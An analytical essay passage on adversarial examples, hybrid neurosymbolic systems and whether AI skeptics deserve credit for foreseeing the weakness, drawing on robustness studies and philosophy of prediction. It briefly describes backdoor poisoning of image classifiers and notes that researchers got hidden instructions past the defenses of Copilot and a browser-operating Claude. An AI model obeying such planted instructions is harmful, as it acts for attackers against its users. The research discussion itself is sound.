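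Hybrids resisted attacks better on tasks like this, where the program supplied arithmetic that an ordinary network had difficulty learning reliably, but they had no general advantage. If an attack makes the network read a 3 as an 8, a program that adds correctly will still give an answer that is 5 too high. On a leaf-identification task, attacks of the usual strength succeeded every time, and Richards and colleagues had to cut the limit on attack strength from 3% to 0.7% before the models showed any resistance.

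Hybrids can also reach right answers through wrong readings. Suppose a program checks only whether two digits are equal. If its network reads every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3, the answers will all still be correct. Richards and colleagues found that hybrids that had learned shortcuts were easier to attack, even when they were as accurate as other models on normal inputs. However, a developer can notice the shortcut in a hybrid by looking at the network's output to the program, while an ordinary network has no such readable step.

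Corallo and colleagues studied a different attack, the backdoor, in which the attacker slips marked pictures with false labels into the training data. The trained model then behaves normally until it is given a picture with the mark. They compared hybrids with matching networks on four tasks and in eight attack settings. The hybrids were more robust on average, but the margin depended on the rules and on the attacker's goal.

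Suppose a program adds the digit in a picture to a number that the attacker can't change, say 5. If the attacker wants the answer to be 2, no digit will produce it, so the attack fails however the network reads the picture. If the attacker wants 9, the attack succeeds if the network reads the digit as a 4. Corallo and colleagues call an answer that the rules permit "reachable". The hybrids did much better when the attacker wanted an unreachable answer, but their rules gave little protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer.

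These results support a narrower forecast than the skeptics usually make. Symbolic rules limit which errors a system can make, and stricter rules leave an attacker fewer errors to exploit. Designers can also write rules as a defense, and Corallo and colleagues cite a hybrid traffic-sign reader that such rules made harder to fool. But the designers have to know in advance which answers make no sense, and that is difficult for a photograph that might show almost anything.

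### The robot and the fourth block

Marcus's favorite recent evidence for hybrids is a Tufts study, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated robot arm played the Tower of Hanoi with numbered blocks in place of discs. The hybrid used neural networks to find the blocks and move the arm, and a conventional planning program to work out the moves. The researchers compared it with two versions of π0, a network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. One version was told only to play the game, and the other received a correct plan one step at a time.

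| System | One move | Three blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 99% | 95% | 78% |
| Network told to play the game | 87% | 34% | 0% |
| Network given a correct plan | 59.6% | 0% | 0% |

None of the systems had trained on the four-block game, and the hybrid had not seen even the three-block game played. It learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a block, whereas each network learned from 300 longer runs, half of them complete games. The hybrid's training took 34 minutes and used about an eightieth of the energy. However, the hybrid had some extra help, because its demonstrations came with labels showing how one arrangement of blocks leads to another.

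The gap on three blocks is weak evidence of a difference in planning. The game takes seven moves, and a robot that succeeds at 87% of its moves would complete seven in a row about 38% of the time, close to the first network's actual 34%. The same calculation gives 93% for the hybrid, which actually achieved 95%. So the hybrid's main advantage was better handling of the blocks. Duggan and colleagues also blame the networks' failures mostly on inaccurate movements.

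The four-block results are better evidence for Marcus. The game then takes fifteen moves, and by the same arithmetic the first network should have won about 12% of the time, but it never won. It appeared to be repeating the three-block solution, which starts by moving the first block to the right, but the four-block game has to start by moving it to the middle. The hybrid's planner worked out a new sequence from the rules, so the extra block only meant more moves to carry out.

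The second network is also a hybrid in a loose sense, because its plans came from outside it. It did worst of all. Duggan and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that its training commands covered too many variations for it to learn any of them well. Adding a planner doesn't help if the network can't carry out the plan, so skeptics who forecast that hybrids will be more reliable need to specify which kind they mean.

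The study measures generalization, and nobody tried to fool any of the robots. The hybrid finds its blocks with a neural network, so an attacker might be able to mislead it through the camera. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) did not test resistance to attack either. In that study, fairly small models outperformed larger ones when a symbolic component allowed only actions that were possible at the time. Marcus acknowledged that the Tufts system was built for one purpose and wrote that the hybrid approach is "not a panacea".

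### What happens when people are the target

Adversarial images can influence people too. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool a group of neural networks, then showed the photographs to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers made more mistakes than they did with unaltered pictures. The researchers kept the viewing time short so that the brain would have little time to process the image further.

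In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People were somewhat more likely than chance to choose the copy that the researchers had altered to make networks classify it as a cat, even when no brightness value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. But a network may classify a picture of a vase as a cat, which is very different from choosing one of two vase pictures as slightly more catlike.

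People therefore seem much harder to fool with such images. But the comparison favors people, as in the human test on CIFAR-10, because the researchers designed the changes to mislead networks. Researchers might find small changes that fool people badly if they could search for them.

The comparison in Go is also uneven, because the ring attacker had practiced against KataGo, but no attacker had practiced against the novice who beat it. An even contest would require the novice to play an enormous number of games without learning from them, which no person does. After losing a few games to the ring trick, a beginner could ask what went wrong and avoid it next time, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until someone retrains it. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily teach novices the defense, and that none of their defended programs was as robust as a human. They also propose defenses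 that would update a program during an attack.

### Whether coding agents are hybrids

In 2026 Marcus wrote that the hybrid systems he had called for had arrived. His example was Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent in which a language model writes software, runs it and fixes the mistakes. Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code on March 31. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to one file of 3,167 lines, much of which consists of if-then statements with 486 branch points. He thought the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized it at once. He wrote that Claude Code is "better because it is neurosymbolic" and called this a "massive vindication".

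If Marcus is right that Claude Code is a hybrid, its successes count in favor of hybrids and its failures count against them. By the same standard, Microsoft's Copilot and the version of Claude that operates a web browser would also be hybrids, since each surrounds a language model with ordinary software. Researchers got hidden instructions past the defenses of both. Marcus says that Claude Code makes plenty of mistakes and still can't be trusted. He regards combining networks with symbols as the first of four steps toward reliable AI, followed by knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. He can therefore blame the failures on the missing steps, but this makes it harder to credit the first step with the successes.

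There are good reasons to doubt the classification. A November 2026 opinion column in Infobae, an Argentine news outlet, explains that the leaked code is the harness, the software around the model. It cites an estimate by researchers in Abu Dhabi and London that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. The rules in the old expert systems contained a specialist's knowledge, whereas in a coding agent that knowledge comes from the model and the harness only manages permissions, tools and memory.

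In 2018, Marcus recommended nearly the reverse, with deep learning handling perception and symbolic systems handling inference and abstraction. The Tufts robot fits that recommendation because its planner decides what to do. In Claude Code, the language model makes most of those decisions. But the ordinary programs it runs perform exact calculations, and Marcus counts calling them as using symbolic AI.

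A second objection is that the models have improved a great deal even with a minimal harness. According to Infobae, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, the test based on unfamiliar games, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November with the same minimal harness. This is hard to reconcile with Marcus's statement that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling", though better training may account for some of the improvement. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% with the minimal harness and 99.1% with one adapted to its own memory features, so the harness clearly matters too.

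Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes instructions and code that each new model makes unnecessary. Apart from the visual interface, he said, most of what remains handles security, permissions and automatic checks. Optimists could take the deletions as a sign that scaling gradually replaces hand-written software, though Marcus could point out that what remains is mostly hard rules.

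Marcus told an interviewer that every company now builds hybrid systems and none wants to admit it. An Infobae columnist disagrees, noting that OpenAI has published an article on "harness engineering" and that Amazon and Google DeepMind openly use the word "neurosymbolic". But he did not find the word "symbolic" in the OpenAI and Anthropic texts he checked, which describe the same work as software engineering.

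"Neurosymbolic" may be too loose a term for settling whether hybrid systems are less easily fooled. Richards and colleagues mention that some researchers consider language models already neurosymbolic, because they read and write separate tokens, or word fragments. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (2024) describes systems that can be seen as either neural networks with symbolic meanings or symbolic systems built from neural parts. If every language model is a hybrid, none can serve as the purely neural comparison needed to test the skeptics' forecast.

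A rule built into the software can prevent a particular error, but the model can still be fooled in other ways. In 2024 OpenAI reported that training alone got a model to answer in an exact format 93% of the time, and that adding a rule that made any other format impossible raised the figure to 100%. In an example from Infobae, a refund assistant instructed never to refund more than $500 will sometimes do so anyway, but a limit in the program that makes the payments will always hold. Even with that limit, an attacker who deceives the model could get a $499 refund for something they never bought. Researchers could measure how much such rules help overall by attacking the same model with and without them and letting the attacker adapt each time, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo.

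## Who deserves credit for a weakness that neural-network researchers found

Experiments on hybrids are too few, and their results too mixed, to vindicate the skeptics, so their case rests mainly on having been right about neural networks. But people who build neural networks discovered the weakness that skeptics cite most often, in 2013, and some of them soon described it as harshly as any critic has. The skeptics could still deserve credit for predicting the weakness, predicting that it would last, or explaining it.

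### The 2013 paper

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of how trained networks represent their inputs. Most of the seven researchers worked at Google or New York University. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, had helped build the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom. Three of the researchers were at Marcus's university, but none of the paper's thirteen references is to him or any other skeptic.

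Szegedy and colleagues reported two findings, the first of which is less famous. Researchers often interpreted a unit in a network by collecting the pictures that activated it most and looking for something they had in common, such as white flowers. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random mixtures of units, and the pictures seemed to have just as much in common. This suggested that a network's information about flowers was spread over many units.

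The researchers also found that tiny, deliberate changes could make a network mislabel pictures. They wrote that they had picked their published examples at random. On handwritten digits, deliberately changing the brightness values, typically by 6% of the full range, cut a network's accuracy to zero. With heavier random noise, the network still labeled 51% of the digits correctly.

The researchers had not expected this result. They reasoned that a network that does well on new pictures should withstand tiny changes, because a tiny change can't turn one kind of object into another. But they used the words "most surprisingly" for a further result, that changes designed to fool one network often fooled another trained on different examples.

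They also fooled a simple linear classifier. The objection that other learning systems share the weakness is therefore as old as the discovery itself.

In his 2018 critique, Marcus wrote that Szegedy and colleagues had "perhaps" been the first to note the weakness. He was right to be cautious, since Battista Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines in the same year as Szegedy's paper.

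### A Potemkin village

In December 2014 Goodfellow and Szegedy, with Jonathon Shlens, reached a conclusion that a skeptic could have written. They said that modern classifiers, even those with excellent test scores, were "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared what the classifiers had built to a "Potemkin village", after the fake settlements that a Russian minister supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. They meant that the classifiers work well on ordinary data but can fail on inputs that would rarely occur naturally.

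Marcus made much the same point in his critique three years later, arguing that networks do well near their training data and break down farther from it. The resemblance helps the skeptics because it shows that informed people with no sympathy for the skeptics' program reached a similar diagnosis. But it also suggests that the field could reach that diagnosis without the skeptics.

Marcus took the weakness as a reason to look beyond deep learning, but Goodfellow and colleagues did not become skeptics and regarded it as something to fix. They noted that people often criticized deep networks in particular for the weakness, although linear classifiers had it too, and they called this criticism "somewhat misguided". Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network with enough hidden units can keep its output constant around each training example while giving different answers for different examples,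 so at least in principle it could resist attack. They admitted that this doesn't show that training will ever find such a network.

### What graceful degradation promised

The finding also matters because of what advocates of neural networks had promised earlier. In the 1980s, people complained that symbolic programs were brittle, and neural networks seemed to offer a solution. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton began by asking what makes people smarter than machines, and noted that people are far better at perceiving objects in natural scenes. They and their allies wanted to build programs that worked more like brains.

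One attraction of neural networks was "graceful degradation". Bechtel (2002), in the textbook *Connectionism and the mind*, lists it under "The Allure of the Connectionist Approach" (connectionism is the older name for work on neural networks). Kutztown University's *PDP Pattern Associator Model to Illustrate Learning and Graceful Degradation*, a page for students, explains that an ordinary program is likely to fail completely if someone slightly corrupts its input or damages the hardware. A person's performance declines gradually, as when recognizing a familiar object in a picture that is somewhat out of focus, and connectionists claimed the same for networks.

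Arithmetic supports the claim. Suppose a network recognizes cats by adding up 100 small pieces of evidence, each worth one point. Sixty count for "cat" and forty against, so the total is 20. An accident then reverses eleven pieces at random. The total will usually be between 9 and 22, so the network will still recognize the cat. The total falls below zero only if all eleven come from the sixty that favored "cat", which happens about once in 400 accidents.

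An attacker who can reverse eleven pieces will choose all of them from those sixty and succeed every time. Spreading knowledge over many connections protects a network against accidents, but not against someone who knows which connections to disturb.

Graceful degradation was a claim about damage and noise, and the 2013 paper does not refute it. The digits that were still recognized under heavy noise even lend it some support. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a related point in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), his slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. He considered the 2013 paper's finding about mixtures of units, if anything, a vindication of 1980s-style connectionism, which had always held that networks spread their knowledge over many units.

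Anyone who had learned that networks degrade gracefully could easily have assumed that a tiny change would do little harm. Szegedy and colleagues assumed roughly the same, though for a different reason. A skeptic who had warned in the 1990s that graceful degradation would not protect a network against a deliberate attack would deserve a great deal of credit, but the skeptics' best-known early texts contain no such warning.

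### Finding the weakness and foreseeing it

The skeptics have almost no claim to the discovery of adversarial examples. At most, they also ran experiments and found other kinds of failure. Marcus reported that his team at the startup Geometric Intelligence had seen game-playing networks fail in a slalom game, much as other networks failed in Breakout when researchers altered the game slightly. The result was useful, but it concerned distribution shift, and others had already published adversarial examples by then.

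The skeptics have a better claim to having predicted the weakness. Marcus argued in 1998 that networks can do well on their training examples and on many new ones without learning the rule a person would learn. Someone persuaded by that argument would have distrusted high test scores and might have been less surprised by the 2013 discovery than the researchers who made it. In that sense, the skeptics' general picture was more accurate.

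A comparable case comes from early nineteenth-century physics, when Augustin Fresnel entered a French Academy of Sciences competition with a theory that light is a wave. The mathematician Siméon Poisson, who believed light was made of particles, worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. By the Academy's account, this seemed to make the theory absurd until François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. The Academy adds that some historians think the story of a mass conversion to the wave theory has been embellished.

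In the fifteen years between the copying experiment and the 2013 discovery, neither Marcus nor his opponents seem to have worked out from his theory that an invisible change to a photograph should fool a network. Fresnel's theory of light had an opponent, Poisson, who derived a vital prediction from it that he thought absurd, and an experiment then confirmed the prediction. If an opponent of Marcus had done the same in 2005, offering the photograph result as proof that the theory was ridiculous, the 2013 paper would have been strong confirmation of the theory.

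People other than the skeptics also distrusted networks in general. Shalizi's slides include a story, which he calls apocryphal, about a network that was supposed to distinguish tanks from trucks in aerial photographs but had learned about parking lots instead. Researchers who told such stories already suspected that networks could be right for the wrong reasons. This supports Zachary Lipton's complaint about unearned credit, at least for the broad warning.

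Someone who issues many warnings will be right about some by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. Marcus's critique lists ten problems with deep learning. To judge his foresight, a grader would need to decide what counts as success before looking at the results, and then count the warnings that failed as well as those that succeeded.

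### Support from a fact that others found

Even if the skeptics did not predict the weakness, it might still support their theory. Philosophers have argued for nearly two centuries about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. William Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance and must be true. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only the "ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and that those grounds, rather than the timing, make the theory more credible.

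The standard example is Mercury's orbit, which shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers knew this long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, agrees with the usual judgment that the orbit supports Einstein's theory, because Einstein did not use it to build the theory. Philosophers call such a fact use-novel.

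By this standard, it doesn't matter that others found adversarial examples. Marcus published the theory of the training space in 1998, so he can't have built it to fit a discovery made in 2013. It is harder to tell whether the theory predicts adversarial examples at all.

Worrall divides a theory into a core and some adjustable parts, and asks which of them accounts for an observation. Seen from Earth, planets sometimes appear to move backward. If Earth and the planets orbit the sun, as Copernicus held, this has to happen whenever one planet passes another. Ptolemy's system, with Earth at the center, doesn't require it, so astronomers gave each planet an extra circular motion and adjusted it to match what they saw. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's theory outright, but it supports the adjusted version of Ptolemy's system only for someone who already has another reason to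 believe that the planets orbit Earth.

Marcus's core claim is that networks fail outside the training space, but his supporters can adjust which features define that space. If the features are pixel brightness levels, the 1998 definition puts a slightly altered photograph inside the space, so the theory gives no reason to expect the network to fail on it. A supporter can choose other features that put the photograph outside. But if the only reason for choosing them is that the network failed, the supporter is changing the theory to fit the result, as Ptolemy's followers did.

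The skeptics could avoid this by choosing the features on other evidence first. For example, they could use the narrow range of ways in which natural photographs vary, which researchers can estimate without attacking any network. If adversarial examples always fell outside that range and harmless changes did not, the examples would support the theory about as well as Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's. The evidence so far is mixed, since Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples both inside and outside that range.

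Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known facts is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A theorist can overfit just as a network can, by matching accidents of the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their approach to a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a theory will predict new data:

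log Pr(data | best-fitting version) − k

The first term is higher when the theory fits the existing data better, and k is the number of adjustable parts. Suppose one theory has two adjustable parts and a fit of −10, and another has six and a fit of −8. The second fits better, but subtracting k gives scores of −12 and −14, so the first theory should do better on new data.

Nobody can calculate such a score for a theory stated in words, but the same lesson applies. A skeptic who stretches "outlier" to cover each new failure improves the theory's fit, but each stretch adds something like an adjustable part. McCoy and colleagues guarded against this by stating which ciphers should be harder for GPT-4 on grounds independent of the test results.

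The date of a prediction matters more for judging the person who made it than for judging the theory behind it. The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined one person who correctly calls 99 coin tosses before they happen and another who recites the same 99 results afterwards. Both then say that the next toss will be heads. Most people would trust only the first, because he is so unlikely to have guessed all 99 tosses that he probably has a reliable method. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), denies that such examples show that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. Even if Worrall is right, someone deciding whether to trust Marcus's next forecast needs to know what Marcus wrote down in advance.

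### Three views of a weakness that lasted

The skeptics have a better claim to credit for expecting the weakness to last than for finding it. Marcus's 2018 advice to look beyond deep learning implied that he expected it to last, and at least some people were more hopeful, including the forecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's contest. But Marcus named no date or level of performance, and the record on the standard test has since risen by about thirty percentage points.

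Even if we give him credit for the forecast, how much it supports his theory depends on what the rival views would have led people to expect. Worrall illustrates the general point with the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of Earth's axis. Newton's and Einstein's theories both account for it naturally, so it supports both and doesn't help us choose between them.

There are three main views of adversarial vulnerability. Skeptics hold that it comes from a defect of neural networks that symbolic methods would cure. A second view is that every system that learns from examples has this weakness. A third is that larger networks and more data will fix it. Each view must account for the fact that by the end of 2025 no classifier had reached 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the standard limit on perturbation size.

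Bayes' rule says how the fact should change someone's confidence in each view:

P(view | fact) = P(view) × P(fact | view) / P(fact)

P(view) is the person's confidence in a view before learning the fact, and P(fact | view) is how likely the fact would be if that view were right. P(fact) is the sum of P(view) × P(fact | view) over all three views, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 100%. The probabilities in the first two columns below are invented.

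| View | Confidence in 2018 | Chance of the fact if the view is right | Confidence after learning the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks have a special defect | 30% | 90% | 45% |
| All learned systems have this limit | 30% | 85% | 42% |
| Scale will fix it | 40% | 20% | 13% |

For the skeptics' view, 0.30 × 0.90 is 0.27. The other two products are 0.255 and 0.08, and the three add up to 0.605. Dividing each product by that total gives 45% for the skeptics' view, 42% for the view that all learned systems have this limit, and 13% for the view that scale will fix the problem, which started as the most probable. A skeptic could truthfully say that the evidence raised the probability of his view from 30% to 45%, but it raised the probability that all learned systems have this limit nearly as much.

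An optimist about scaling would object that 20% is too low, because perhaps nobody has scaled up far enough. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching the ceiling on this test by size alone would take far more computation than anyone has used. With 60% in place of 20%, confidence in scaling falls only from 40% to 31%. This objection is reasonable from someone who always thought the fix would take decades, but less convincing from someone who expected ordinary progress to remove the problem, because networks trained without a defense have grown enormously since 2018 and remain easy to fool.

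Linear classifiers, decision trees and support vector machines are vulnerable too, which helps separate the first two views because it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose it had a 30% chance on the skeptics' view, 95% if all learned systems have the limit, and 50% if scale will fix it. After also accounting for this fact, the probabilities of the three views become 22%, 67% and 11%.

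But anyone who had read the 2013 paper already knew about linear classifiers in 2018. If a person is certain of a fact, its probability is 1, and applying Bayes' rule to it doesn't change the probability of any view. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Colin Howson's solution, used in the example above, is to choose the starting probabilities as if one didn't yet know the fact. Worrall doubts that anyone can say coherently what they would have believed without knowing it.

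A skeptic can also avoid the result of the second calculation by broadening the theory. Marcus has sometimes criticized machine learning in general, and if his view is that all learning from examples is vulnerable, it also implies a 95% chance of the failures seen in linear classifiers. The figures then become 48%, 45% and 7%. But the first two views would then imply nearly the same things about learned systems. They would differ mainly on whether adding symbolic parts helps, so only attacks on comparable hybrids could distinguish between them.

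### Who explained it

Marcus traced the weakness to the limits of the training space. The best argument for giving him credit is that researchers in the field have often given similar explanations. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the inputs that cause these errors are so improbable that a test set hardly ever includes one, although there is one near almost every picture. Shalizi noted that even ten million training images leave big gaps around every example, and that training doesn't penalize a network for what it does in those gaps. "IOW, the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do," he wrote. He asked whether networks needed many more images, and how many a baby has seen by its first birthday.

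These explanations came three or four years before Marcus's and were more specific. In the discussion of Shalizi's slides, a listener named David Choi wondered whether the effect was common to high-dimensional spaces, where most points in a region lie close to its boundary. Justin Gilmer and colleagues proved something similar for spheres in 2018. In notes on a related paper from December 2014, Shalizi wrote that perhaps any method that works with that many features was vulnerable, which is the view that all learned systems have this limit. He suggested testing it on a support vector machine.

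Marcus's theory of the training space dates from 1998, so he could claim to have had the general idea first, but he applied it to adversarial examples only after others had found them and begun to explain them. His one sentence on the subject also doesn't explain why one small change fools a network when another of the same size does not.

Nobody else has earned full credit for an explanation either. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a linear account that was precise enough to test. It assumes that a network behaves almost like a linear function in the small region between a picture and its altered copy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by calculating exactly where, along the line between the two, a network switches from one linear function to another. It found many switches, and significantly more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction,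 which is the opposite of what the linear account implies. Goodfellow and colleagues may therefore have been wrong about deep networks.
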